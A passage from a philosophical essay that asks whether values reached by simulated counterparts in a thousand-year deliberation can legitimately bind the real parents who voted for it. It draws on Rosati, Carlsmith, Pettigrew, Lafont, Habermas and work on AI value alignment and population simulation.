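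Suppose an adviser must live several possible lives and then rank them. She has already lived in three capital cities and now tries life in the village where she was born. A villager who never thought of leaving might be deeply contented there, but the adviser keeps comparing the village with the cities. If somebody wipes her memory before each new life, she will experience each one properly. But she needs all the memories back to rank the lives, and then she has several sets of standards and no obvious way to choose among them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these adviser theories remove do much to shape how we are able to value things at all.

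The participants in the running case each live one very long life, so they avoid the worst of this. But by year 1000, a participant has known dozens of ways to bring up a child. Even if she has a perfect record of an ordinary afternoon at the school gate, she can no longer feel what it was like for someone who took schools for granted. Her opinion that her original would lose little by giving up such afternoons is therefore less reliable than it looks.

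Rosati objects that the fully informed adviser may no longer be recognisably the person being advised. Whether a woman chooses a religious or a secular life partly decides who she becomes. Someone who fully held both outlooks would be neither the religious woman nor the secular one, and it is unclear why either should accept that person's advice as her own.

Murphy compares these worries with an older dispute about John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from the choices of imaginary people in an idealised situation. Critics asked whether those imaginary choices could bind actual people. The parents' case is slightly different because they did vote at 8 a.m. to run the simulation and act on its outcome, though none of them voted to become someone who disapproves of who they are now.

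### Rosati's two conditions

In 1996 Rosati proposed a way to keep an informed self's judgement relevant without letting it float free of the actual person. The proposal, known as two-tier internalism, sets a necessary condition. As Hawkins restates it, something is good for a person only if both of these are true:

1. If she were under ideally authoritative conditions, and considered her actual self's situation as someone about to take that self's place, she would want it for her actual self.
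2. Under ordinary optimal conditions, she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

Ideally authoritative conditions are ones that improve her judgement until it can't go wrong. Ordinary optimal conditions are the ones most people are in most of the time. They exclude sleep, drunkenness, delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression. To meet the second requirement, she only has to care about what her better-placed self would want, so that if she learned what that was, she would have some motivation to pursue it. She doesn't have to want the thing now, or even see anything good in it.

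The words "about to take that self's place" change the question. A participant whose children have left school can condemn schools without losing anything herself. To meet the first requirement, she has to imagine waking up at 4:45 p.m. with a mortgage, a shift the next morning and a boy who expects to see his friends. Some participants who were sure that schools should close might then ask for a year's notice.

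The second requirement is about the mother. Her horror at 4:46 p.m. doesn't show that she fails it, because intense emotion is one of the excluded conditions. The operators should wait until she is calm and ask whether she cares what she would want after a thousand years of good reflection, rather than whether she agrees about schools. She could sincerely answer yes and still disagree about schools.

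She might also have answered yes at eight in the morning and no the following week, though she was equally calm both times and the only difference was that she had since seen the result. The later answer could be mere stubbornness, or it could be the wiser one, since learning where a process leads is a reasonable way to find out whether you trust it. The condition as stated doesn't settle which.

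A mother can accept the authority of Rosati's ideal conditions, in which her judgement cannot go wrong, without accepting the authority of a particular simulation that finished that afternoon. Hawkins is also sceptical of the ideal itself. She doubts that anyone can describe conditions that a real person could occupy and that would reliably reveal all the truths about that person's good.

### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

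*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. This view has been something like Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, but several things about it bother him.

Carlsmith suspects that the view is appealing because of easy cases. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. Like Fred with the boxes, he is only wrong about a fact. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Carlsmith asks why her wish about the desire should outrank the desire itself, since both are hers. Yudkowsky's claim that Fred does not really want to kill Steve depends partly on the same ranking.

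Carlsmith assumes that human values are tangled up with beliefs and habits, which would make people harder to extrapolate than Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a particular slot. An engineer could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check the slot to confirm that its values had stayed the same. If humans have no such slot, nobody could inspect a participant in year 600 and tell whether she understood her old values better or had exchanged them for new ones.

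To show how foreign an idealised self could be, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information. He thinks this would take something like a brain the size of a galaxy, so he calls this self galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that no present human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it's kind of like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. It probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe gravely warns him that the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

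The thought experiment assumes that Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure himself, but he still doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply become an alien that developed from Carlsmith's psychology. If galaxy Joe has authority because he grew out of Carlsmith, a galaxy-brained creature that grew out of a dog could have the same authority. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog called Fido should consult such a creature that was once Fido. It seems strange to give it much say over what Fido truly values, and he wonders what makes humans different.

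The parents have an easier time than Carlsmith in one way, because they know what a school is and so can understand the verdict even if they can't understand the reasons. But the same doubt arises about whether the participants have gained an insight or gone badly wrong.

Another of his cases suggests that an accurate forecast would not resolve it. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns altruists into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that reading it would convert you too. You might regard the book as brainwashing, even though you know you would regard it as a revelation after reading it. Bentham's Bulldog's argument from the poisoned drink fails here, because you can sensibly refuse to read the book even though the forecast is perfect.

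The natural response is to specify which procedures count as reflection and which as brainwashing. Carlsmith thinks this is hard to do without relying on somebody's values. If a person's present attitudes determine the right procedure, those attitudes may conflict, and she can't be mistaken about the procedure even though she can be mistaken about everything else. If her idealised attitudes determine it, the account is circular, and a procedure that turned her into a paperclip maximiser could also make her approve of that procedure.

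Carlsmith also can't find a natural place to stop. Suppose someone defines what is valuable for you as what ten copies of you would want after a thousand years of thought, provided they never took a step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. The fast machine in the running case makes this worse, because a hundred such checks, one after another, would cover 100,000 subjective years and take only about five weeks.

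Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, or that some vagueness might be tolerable, since few versions of him would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. But he concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value unless you choose to let them, and that people have to create themselves, often in the present. On this view, the mother may decide how much weight, if any, to give the participants' verdict. A slaveholder in 1800 would have been equally free to ignore his better-informed self. Carlsmith acknowledges such uncomfortable implications, because a view that bases value on a person's own attitudes has to allow that someone could have dreadful values without making any mistake.

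### Why it might matter how values change

Two philosophers have described what the mother missed by staying at work. Agnes Callard writes about aspiration, in which a person learns to value something through her own effort. Someone who can't yet hear much in classical music might go to concerts and take a class because she wants to come to love it. At first she only dimly grasps what there is to love. If she succeeds, the new value is her achievement, and she couldn't have gained it just by being told that she would enjoy Brahms.

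In John Christman's account of autonomy, a desire is a person's own if she would not repudiate the way she came to have it, once she considered that history clearly. A desire that came from a parent or a friend can still be her own. But if a man discovers that he dislikes his neighbours because a hypnotist told him to, he will probably disown the dislike, even if he still feels it.

Neither account requires the change to take a particular number of years. Gradual change helps because it gives people time to make an effort and to reconsider. For example, a family might try a year without school, regret the loneliness, and try again with four other families. By the time they decide to give up on schools, they can look back on these attempts and understand what they are losing.

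People also seem to want to make big decisions themselves. The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher L. A. Paul begin *Uncomfortable Decisions* (2022) with a joke about a behavioural economist who agonises over a job offer. Her friend tells her to do what she teaches and list the pros and cons, weight each one and add them up. She yells that this is serious. Bloom and Paul point out that people happily use lists and ratings for information but become uneasy when the list determines the decision.

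Bloom and Paul distinguish autonomy, which they use to mean keeping control of the decision, from authenticity, which requires choosing with an understanding of what each possible life would be like. Suppose a benevolent AI studies people like the economist and picks her job for her. The decision is neither autonomous nor authentic. If the AI only gives her the numbers and she chooses, the decision is autonomous but still not authentic. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable choosing this way. Paul doubts it, because the economist can't learn from the numbers what living each life would be like.

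A machine that closed the schools overnight would be like the AI that declines the offer. Operators who published the verdict and let each family decide would be like the AI that hands over the numbers, so Bloom and Paul would probably disagree about how the parents would feel. In either case, the parents' unease bears more directly on perceived legitimacy than on actual legitimacy.

Paul's argument also raises a problem for gradual change. Someone who becomes a dentist will come to care about what dentists care about and be glad she didn't become a pianist, but if she had become a pianist, she would be glad of that instead. So even if she changed slowly and with effort, her sincere approval of the result doesn't show that she chose well.

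Psychologists might add that the mother's original values are less settled than she thinks. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, describe an experiment about attending a professor's poetry reading. People first asked about paying $10 to attend had a higher opinion of the reading than people first asked about accepting $10 to attend. Many apparently had no settled preference until someone asked. If the mother's attachment to schools were similarly unsettled, she would have less reason to complain that a stranger's values had displaced hers.

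People's attachment to schools is probably more central to who they are than an opinion about a poetry reading. McCoy and Ullman also report research by Chen and colleagues, who asked people which of their traits caused which others, and how much changing a trait would disrupt who they were. People expected more disruption from changing a trait that caused many others. A teacher's belief in schooling may be a reason for her choice of work, her friendships and the way she raises her children. The verdict would threaten much more of who she is than it would for a father who sends his son to school because everyone else does.

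### Weighing the selves together

The mother and her counterpart disagree, and a compromise might give each of them some weight. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which of a person's values should guide a decision when those values change. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating. But she would come to value conformity more in the job, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Blandine longed for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. Friends then invite her to join a band. It isn't obvious whether Aneri's future values or Blandine's past ones should count.

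Pettigrew's answer is to take a weighted average over the different selves. To see what this might mean for schools, suppose a participant's values count as +1 for keeping them in each of her first 600 subjective years, and as −1 in each of the remaining 400. If every year has equal weight, the average is

(600 − 400) / 1,000 = +0.2,

and the schools stay open, even though the participant at the end of the run is certain that they should close. If the operators let the run continue to year 3,000 and she never changes back, the average is (600 − 2,400) / 3,000 = −0.6, and the schools close. The two sides balance at year 1,200. Whoever decides when to stop the machine would be deciding about the schools.

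Weighting the selves by clock time would give nearly the opposite result. The participant's 400 years of opposition take about three and a half hours. If the mother lives for another 40 years and keeps her opinion, she outweighs that opposition by 100,000 to one.

The +1 and −1 also assume a common scale. In the standard theory that Pettigrew starts from, a utility function *U*, which measures how much someone values each outcome, represents her values just as well after multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant:

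*U*′ = *αU* + *β*, with *α* > 0.

Pettigrew compares this with Celsius and Fahrenheit, which are equally good scales for the same temperatures. If the operators multiply the participant's numbers by ten, the numbers still represent her values correctly, but −10 for each of her last 400 years would easily outweigh the mother's +1. A further argument is needed to show how one self's scale corresponds to another's, and he devotes a chapter to the problem.

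Even with the right scale and weights, the comparison with Aneri fails, because Aneri will become the officer who values conformity if she joins the police, whereas the mother will never become the participant. It is therefore doubtful that the participant belongs on the list of the mother's selves.

### Does ownership pass to the originals?

The participants have done nearly everything that these accounts ask for, while the originals have done very little of it.

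| What makes a value someone's own | Simulated participant | Original at 4:45 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to value it by her own effort (Callard) | Yes, over centuries | No |
| Not repudiating how she came to have it (Christman) | Apparently yes | She doesn't have it yet |
| Making the decision herself (Bloom and Paul on autonomy) | Yes | She only voted for the run |
| Understanding what the new life would be like (Bloom and Paul on authenticity) | Increasingly, as families try it | No |

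A defender of the fast run could say that the participant's effort counts for the mother because they share everything up to eight o'clock, which makes them the same person in the sense that matters. But while the participant remembers the mother's morning as part of her own history, the mother can't anticipate the participant's centuries as part of hers. She could reasonably say that they share a past, and that everything the participant did afterwards belongs to the participant.

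A woman might spend thirty years turning against schools and then forget those years. She may be bewildered when her friends tell her what she used to believe. But she did the work of changing her mind and, unlike the mother, she could find evidence of it in her letters and old quarrels.

Copying the participant's memories into the mother would make her seem to remember the doubts, the failed experiments and the slow change of mind. Whether this would make the values hers depends on which history she has to approve. She would probably approve of the centuries she now seemed to remember, but she might repudiate the evening on which engineers put those memories into her head. The new memories would also influence her judgement of the engineers, so Carlsmith's point about procedures that ratify themselves would apply to her approval. The same worry applies more weakly to the participants, because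 their history has shaped how they judge it.

The mother's vote at 8 a.m. makes the inquiry partly her own, but it doesn't make the conclusion hers. She may pass Christman's test more easily than Callard's. If she adopts the verdict on trust and is later content to have trusted a process she voted for, she doesn't repudiate the history of her new belief, which satisfies Christman. But she still hasn't learned to see what is wrong with schools, as Callard requires.

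She could start learning, though, by using the record of the deliberation as a teacher. People who aspire to value something usually rely on teachers who already value it. She might begin with a vague sense that her son is less curious than he was at four, then read how a family in subjective year 90 dealt with the same suspicion. The participants' work would help her without counting as hers. Learning this way would take far longer than an evening, but the values she came to hold would be her own, and they might differ slightly from the participants'.

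### Being served by values one does not hold

Perhaps the parents don't need to own the values. A good vet serves Fido even though Fido has no say in his treatment and doesn't understand it. Fred did not have to understand anything about boxes to be better off with the diamond. On this reply, the originals only have to live the good life that the participants discover how to bring about.

Hawkins's work on well-being suggests a limit. She distinguishes goods a person already has from goods she could have. She argues that if a person is aware of a good she already has, she must respond to it positively in some way or have a continuing positive engagement with it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known. Hawkins's example is Samia, a newspaper writer who takes no pleasure in writing, is unhappy doing it and sees no value in it. It is very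 hard to believe that writing is good for Samia now. By the same standard, closing the schools does not yet benefit a mother who can see nothing good about it.

Life without schools could still be the best choice for the mother. Hawkins imagines Miserable Martha, an artist who suffers from recurring depression and believes that it improves her art. Medication would alter her personality and make her less creative, but give her healthy relationships and other satisfying pursuits. Even if this were the best continuation of her life, Martha might know all the facts about it between depressions and still feel no pull towards it, especially if she can't identify with the person she would become. Hawkins doesn't think her lack of interest counts against that life being best for her. The operators could similarly tell the mother that life without schools would be good for her once she had changed,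 but not that it was already good for her.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests how to judge such a forecast. It argues that a life should be judged by how you feel about it while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt if you had never led it is irrelevant. The mother's dread on the first evening would then count for little. But the operators would still need to know how the mother herself would feel next spring, with her own temper, her own friends and her son at home. The participant's enthusiasm in year 1000 is not enough to show this, because the participant will not be leading her life. If she would be glad, the values have served her before she has come to hold them.

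The reply is much weaker when the values require a sacrifice. Suppose the participants conclude that one adult in every family should give up paid work to spend the day with the children, and that this is worth the sacrifice. A mother who shared the conclusion would lose her salary but gain something she cared about, while one who never came to share it would only lose her salary, however good the reasoning was.

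Rosati's first requirement gives the mother some protection if the operators apply it carefully. A participant who expects to take the mother's place while keeping all her own convictions may gladly accept the sacrifice. If she expects to take on the mother's attachments as well, she knows she will experience the change mainly as a loss. She might still recommend it for the child's sake, but she could no longer say she was recommending it for the mother's.

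The mother has less connection to the value than someone whose own values have changed, as one of Pettigrew's cases shows. Fernando can join a scheme that will donate 10 percent of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He wants to join now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. The retired Fernando would give up money for a value he no longer held, but he would remember holding it and would have signed the form himself. The mother would give something up for a value that she had never held and that her counterpart acquired while she was at work.

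Defenders of the fast run can answer that it was meant to serve the children, not the mother. If schooling harms children, they benefit from ending it, and a parent's duty not to harm her child doesn't depend on whether the duty is good for her or feels like her own. This is a serious answer, and anyone would give the slaveholder the same one. But it now relies on schooling actually being wrong, rather than on the participant being a better-informed version of the mother. A stranger with the same evidence could have told her that schooling is wrong. Until she sees the evidence herself, she is being asked to give up her salary because a participant who started out as her says she should.

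## The view that those affected must take part themselves

The mother could object that she hasn't agreed to close schools, even if she grants that her counterpart is as good a version of her as anyone could build and that she would turn against schools if she had a thousand years to think.

Suppose a government's pollsters know exactly how everyone will vote. The government cancels the election and swears in the candidate who would have won. The country gets the leader it would have chosen, but most people would still think the government had no right to do this.

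Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, distinguish two kinds of reason for accepting an AI system's moral decisions: evidence that the decisions are right, and political grounds for going along with decisions one disputes. They consider three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting moral judgements from a crowd, training a system on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written list of principles. They argue that none gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason of either kind. The thousand-year run is more ambitious, and if it is accurate, it may give the parents evidence that schooling is wrong. But it is unclear what political reason they would have to accept the closure, since they were at work while others deliberated.

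### How much turns on "could"

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made participation central to morality. His discourse principle holds that a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse (Habermas, 1998). A practical discourse is a discussion in which people settle what to do by giving each other reasons. *Habermas' Theory of Discourse Ethics* quotes an earlier wording, which requires that norms "meet (or could meet)" with the approval of all affected.

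If the principle requires everyone's actual approval, it blocks the closure, because most parents reject the verdict against schools. If it requires only that everyone could approve, the operators might claim that the simulation has shown this, and the principle could then support the closure.

Habermas criticizes Kant for assuming that each person can imagine herself into everyone else's situation and work out alone what they could all accept. That may be possible among people who lead similar lives. Where their lives and interests differ, Habermas thinks that people have to communicate, so that each can test a proposed norm from her own understanding of herself and the world. This suggests that a norm might be valid before anyone has discussed it, but that nobody can establish its validity by thinking on everyone's behalf.

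The simulation does better than Kant's solitary thinker, because the parents' counterparts argue with each other for centuries. If the models are accurate, this looks a lot like the discourse Habermas asked for. But by the year 600, the mother's counterpart tests the norm from the viewpoint of someone who has spent that long in the simulation, and the mother herself has not tested it.

It also matters whether agreement makes a norm right or is only a sign that it is right. The simulated participants' agreement could be such a sign, but if agreement makes the norm right, much more depends on whose agreement it is. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) describes a decades-long debate with Habermas over this question. She holds that agreement is only a sign, and she attributes the other view to him. Her view may leave more room for the simulation, but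 she objects on political grounds to letting a small group decide for everyone, because people who impose a rule on others by force have to do more than get the rule right.

### A contract nobody signed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's imaginary choices in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose that on Monday you don't know what your painting is worth and would sell it for $100, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. A court should not make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed to on Monday.

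In the parents' case, by contrast, the hypothetical selves know more than the parents do. But changing the painting example to match doesn't help the operators much. Suppose you would sell the painting for $100 if you understood art better, because you would see that it was ugly. A collector who takes it from your wall and leaves $100 on the table has still stolen it.

Dworkin did find a use for hypothetical agreement. In his example, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because he is winning. Telling him that he would have agreed before the game to abandon any hand played with a short deck points out that the rule is obviously fair and that he objects only because he wants the money. It doesn't show that he is bound by a promise.

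If the operators tell the parents that they would have agreed, the operators are likewise pointing to the reasons that would have persuaded them. The operators could just present those reasons, and if the parents can follow them, the operators hardly need to mention the hypothetical agreement. If the reasons are too distant for the parents to follow, the operators can't appeal to obvious fairness and can rely only on an agreement the parents never made.

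### Blind deference

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on behalf of a larger public. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) opposes giving such groups the power to decide, because it would require everyone else to defer blindly. In her sense, someone defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made herself after thinking it over with the relevant information. For example, a voter defers blindly if she chooses a candidate by tossing a coin, but not if she chooses one who shares her general outlook, even if she knows nothing about an issue such as fishing quotas.

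Suppose two parents voted yes to a simulated deliberation. The mother expected it to reveal what she would think after long reflection. The father wanted whatever was correct, even if he would hate it. Lafont discusses a similar contrast in reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin. Goodin described one citizen who accepts majority rule because it will most often give her what she wants, and another who accepts it because majorities are most likely to be right. He thought that neither deferred blindly. Lafont agrees about the first citizen but thinks the second does defer blindly, since a correct decision could go against everything that citizen values. By Lafont's standard, the father also defers blindly.

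She also doubts that the father can make the verdict his own just by trusting it is correct. People can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons, and which reason is right affects what else they should believe. If the participants condemned schools because sitting indoors all day harms children, the father can keep the piano teacher and the Saturday football club. If they decided that no adult may direct a child's day, he may have to give up both and stop setting a bedtime. If he knows only the verdict, he can obey it, but he can't work out what else to change his mind about.

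The mother's vote is harder for Lafont to criticise. If the simulation is accurate, the mother has an excellent reason to expect its result to match what she would think on reflection, because that is what the machine computes. Her deference would not be blind by Lafont's definition, and she would have better grounds for it than most people have for trusting a politician.

An ordinary mini-public can't offer her this. Lafont argues that when such a group splits, outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does. This seems too strong. If 65 percent of a random sample take one side, an outsider who knows nothing else about herself has roughly a 65 percent chance of taking it too. But people know other things about themselves, and a woman who runs a village school might reasonably expect to be among the other 35 percent. In the running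 case she wouldn't need to guess, because she has a counterpart of her own, and the operators could send her a letter saying how it voted.

The letter would be less reassuring after a thousand years of deliberation than after a weekend of it. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, compares a mini-public to a mirror, because its members resemble the public, and to a filter, because deliberation improves their opinions. She argues that the more deliberation changes their opinions, the less they resemble anyone outside the group. She warns that they could become "the ultimate usurpers", because their initial likeness to the public makes it hard to notice when they no longer resemble it. This would be very hard to notice in a simulated woman with the mother's name and childhood memories.

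The operators could rely on the quality of the participants' deliberation instead of claiming that the participants resemble the parents. But Lafont questions why the group should then resemble the public at all. Courts exclude biased jurors, and a panel that included foreigners or experts might reach better decisions. By the same reasoning, the operators should simulate the wisest people they can model, even if none of them has a child at a local school. They would also have had little reason to ask the parents to vote.

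Lafont thinks people who impose a rule owe a justification to those who must obey it. In one of her examples, a mother forbids her son to text while driving. She is right, but she still owes him an explanation that takes his objections seriously. Lafont then changes the rule to a ban on a vegan diet, and the son might win that argument. Giving people reasons therefore means risking that they will change your mind. The operators run no such risk at 4:45 p.m., because the participants have already finished deliberating. A bus driver could still tell the operators that her shift starts at six, and that the participants may have spent so long without needing wages that they forgot to consider who would look after her daughter.

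A decision made without the public may also not last. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission partly representative of ordinary people should oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians can exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that such manipulation would be unlikely to bring back the death penalty in Europe, because an overwhelming majority of citizens there have settled the question for themselves. A commission that bypassed citizens would leave them as easy to manipulate as before. Similarly, if the schools closed on Monday, parents might be running classes at home by the end of the week, and the first politician to promise to reopen the schools would probably win.

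### What a deliberating sample shows

Defenders of mini-publics can answer that somebody has to decide, and that uninformed opinion is a poor guide. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll to find a better one. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced information and moderated discussion, and then ask again. Because the sample's opinions match the public's at the start, Fishkin claims, as Lafont explains, that its opinions at the end show what the public would think if it were well informed and had the chance to deliberate.

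Deliberation can change people's opinions substantially. In a Deliberative Poll in Japan, it reduced support for replacing the state pension system with individual investment accounts from 69 percent to 29 percent, apparently because people realised they would have to bear the investment risk. A government that followed an ordinary opinion poll instead would hardly be more democratic, since most citizens don't take part in those either.

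This is a good argument for paying attention to the sample. It doesn't follow that the sample may decide, and Fishkin distinguishes a few hundred people speaking for a nation from the whole citizenry speaking for itself. The Japanese example is also easy to accept because anyone can understand investment risk in a minute. A citizen who missed the weekend could hear about the risk on the news and change her mind too. The participants in the running case had far longer than a weekend, and their reasons may be too long to explain in a news report.

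Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman also proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which everyone would have the chance to deliberate. This would largely meet Lafont's objection, because few people would have to defer to a discussion they could not join. The parents could hold such a day about schools. Although they would have only one day, compared with their counterparts' thousand years, they would do the deliberating themselves.

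Missing the discussion may matter less than it seems. In a study published in 2003, Goodin and Simon Niemeyer looked at a citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' opinions changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens in a person's own head, where she can imagine other people's positions and argue with them.

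This seems to support giving each parent the information and time to think, since her own reflection changes her mind. The operators might instead take it as support for letting a computer do the deliberating. Habermas's criticism of Kant still applies, because a mother who has always worked regular hours may not think of the bus driver's six o'clock shift until the bus driver mentions it.

### Representatives, infants and the unborn

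Parents already obey laws they had no part in writing. Lafont does not object to this in itself, since she accepts delegation. Voters can delegate without knowing much about an issue if they have reason to think their representatives share their aims. They can also criticise their representatives between elections and vote them out at the next one.

The speed of the run makes this kind of control impossible. Four simulated years pass in about two minutes, so to hold elections every four simulated years, the parents would have to vote 250 times before 4:45 p.m. If they vote only at the beginning, they elect representatives for a thousand-year term. Few people would regard a parliament elected in the year 1026 as representing them now, even if it had sat continuously since then.

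Some of the people a policy affects, such as infants and people who will be born next century, can't take part in any deliberation. If a policy needed the actual agreement of everyone it affects to be legitimate, hardly any policy would be. So people rely on hypothetical agreement in these cases. When an unconscious woman is bleeding, a surgeon operates because the patient would want it, and nobody objects that she never agreed.

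Once the patient wakes up, however, the surgeon has to ask her, because her hypothetical consent was a substitute for an answer she couldn't give. The mother can be asked now, and she has an opinion about schools. The operators can reasonably consult a simulation about what people not yet born would want, because those people can't be asked. Using one to overrule people who can answer is much harder to justify.

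But the closure is meant to serve the children, who had no vote at eight o'clock. A parent who insists on her own right to take part has to explain why she may decide for a seven-year-old without his agreement. The usual answer is that she knows him, is responsible for him and will hand the decision over as he grows up. This is reasonable, but it justifies her authority only as long as she uses it for his good. It is also a reason to ask the children, many of whom are old enough to say what they think of school.

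### Voting for an unknown result

Lafont thinks free consent isn't enough for self-government, so she would probably reject the argument that the vote at eight o'clock makes the closure the population's own decision. In her view, citizens who authorise a dictator to make all political decisions don't live in a democracy, even if they chose him freely and can dismiss him later, because they have agreed to stop taking part. She allows that such an arrangement might still benefit them.

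People often consent to decisions without knowing what they will be, but a referendum can authorise an unknown decision more easily than an unknown standard for making decisions. A patient who signs a form before an operation may let the surgeon do whatever proves necessary, though she knows what he is trying to achieve, so she can tell when he has gone beyond her consent, for example by removing a healthy kidney to sell it. The participants' mandate is to act on whatever values they come to hold, so nothing they decide could go beyond it, and the parents can't say in advance what would count as abuse.

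A ballot paper could limit the mandate or let the population withdraw it.

| Type of delegation | What the operators may do | What the parents keep | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Act within a stated range, such as changing school hours or legalising home education | Knowledge of the worst that can happen | A correct verdict outside the range has no effect |
| Revocable | Act on any result until a later vote reverses it | The power to undo the decision | Some consequences may be impossible to undo |
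| Irrevocable | Act on any result permanently | Nothing beyond having voted | It binds people who never voted |

A central bank is an example of limited delegation. Most voters can't judge a change in interest rates, but they know that the bank has no power over marriage law. A mandate to adjust the school day within limits set by the parents would be similar, and the parents would still decide whether to keep schooling at all. The drawback is that if schooling really is a grave wrong, the operators could only shorten the day.

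Revocable delegation is more controversial. On Lafont's reading, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge holds that citizens don't defer blindly to an institution if they authorised it and can withdraw its authority. Lafont replies that a power to dismiss the decision-maker gives citizens no influence over what it decides in the meantime. In the running case, the decision would come the same day. Revocation would still help the parents a good deal, because they lost the chance to object midway but could object afterwards. It has to be possible to reverse the decision, though. A vote to reopen the schools two years later may come too late if the teachers have found other jobs and the buildings have become flats. Combining limits with revocation would help, for instance by letting the operators close a few schools for a year and requiring a new vote before they close any others.

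It is very hard to defend handing over a decision irrevocably when no one knows what the result will be. The seven-year-old will be old enough to vote in eleven years, and he would find that his parents had already given the decision away for good. People sometimes have reason to bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, but he knew what he would be tempted to do and bound only himself.

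### Using the simulation without letting it decide

People who share Lafont's view can still find uses for a thousand-year run. Lafont wants minorities to be able to use mini-publics to challenge established majorities. If a representative sample comes to share a minority's view after learning the facts, the minority has independent evidence that its view deserves a hearing. The few critics of schooling could use the verdict in this way, and everyone else would then have a reason to examine their arguments instead of dismissing them as cranks. Lafont doesn't want the public to treat such evidence as authoritative, because its purpose is to reopen a debate. The parents should therefore not vote for closure merely because the machine recommended it.

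Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, would draw a similar line between discovering a proposal and justifying it. AI systems may help to find and draft moral proposals, but their output gives nobody a reason to accept one. He sets five conditions for legitimate AI-assisted ethical deliberation:

1. Identifiable human beings supply the decisive moral premises and the final justification, and explicitly endorse them.
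2. AI systems only help to discover options, and their output carries no justifying weight.
3. Each proposal takes the form of a clear, step-by-step procedure that people can examine and criticise.
4. People debate the proposal without AI and decide whether to accept, reject or amend it, and they record their reasons and any dissent under the names of those responsible.
5. People monitor what happens, and must revise or revoke the policy if the results differ from the expectations that justified it.

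The plan to close the schools on Monday fails the fourth condition outright. Whether it fails the first depends partly on what the simulated participants are. Rivelli, writing about language models, argues that no machine can choose among moral frameworks just by learning from data, so people have to supply the moral premises. This argument has less force against the simulated participants than against a chatbot, because they began with the parents' own moral premises. Accountability is a bigger problem. The participants won't have to find childcare next week, and nobody outside the simulation can hold them responsible if they were wrong.

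Rivelli's conditions might still not satisfy Lafont. In his detailed procedure, an interdisciplinary committee makes the human-only decision, so parents who weren't on the committee would have to defer to it instead of to the machine. His fifth condition also assumes that people know what a bad outcome would look like. If closing the schools was supposed to respect a kind of freedom that the parents don't yet recognise, they may see only bored children where the participants in the deliberation would have seen a success.

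Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, discuss simulations in which language models play the members of a population so that policymakers can forecast how the population will behave. One of their rules is "do not simulate populations without their participation". They argue that the community should help choose the scenarios, the behavioural assumptions and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and that asking people to comment only once the results are in is not enough. Before the results inform any recommendation, people should also get a plain-language account of them and a formal opportunity to contest how others interpret them.

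In the running case, parents might insist on a scenario in which schools improve over the centuries, so that the participants don't compare today's schools with an imaginary life without schools. They might notice that the model includes no grandparents. They would also want some control over who could use the simulation, since a machine that accurately models how parents change their minds could help someone manipulate them. Luo and colleagues raise this kind of danger when they imagine a simulation of immigrants that could help either to design better services or to plan deportations.

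They also want developers to treat any divergence between a model's output and what the community reports about itself as a failure of the model, which is difficult to combine with value extrapolation. The rule makes sense for a forecast of how people will behave next year, but applied strictly to extrapolation, it would exclude every result from which the parents could learn something new. It could still apply to the beginning of the run. If the participants already sound unlike the parents in the first subjective month, when little has happened to change them, the parents have good grounds to stop it. If a mother protests at year 600 that she would never think such a thing, the model may be wrong or her counterpart may have learned something, and she can't tell which from having taken part in the design.

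The right to contest the result also requires somebody with the power to uphold a challenge. If the operators hear the parents' objections and close the schools anyway, the parents have only been consulted. A court or an elected assembly could delay the closure until the operators had answered them. The operators may object that this lets people who have thought about schools for a few weeks veto the conclusion of people who have thought about them for a thousand years. Lafont would presumably answer that the parents are the ones who have to live under the decision.

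## The view that reflection should be slow or staged

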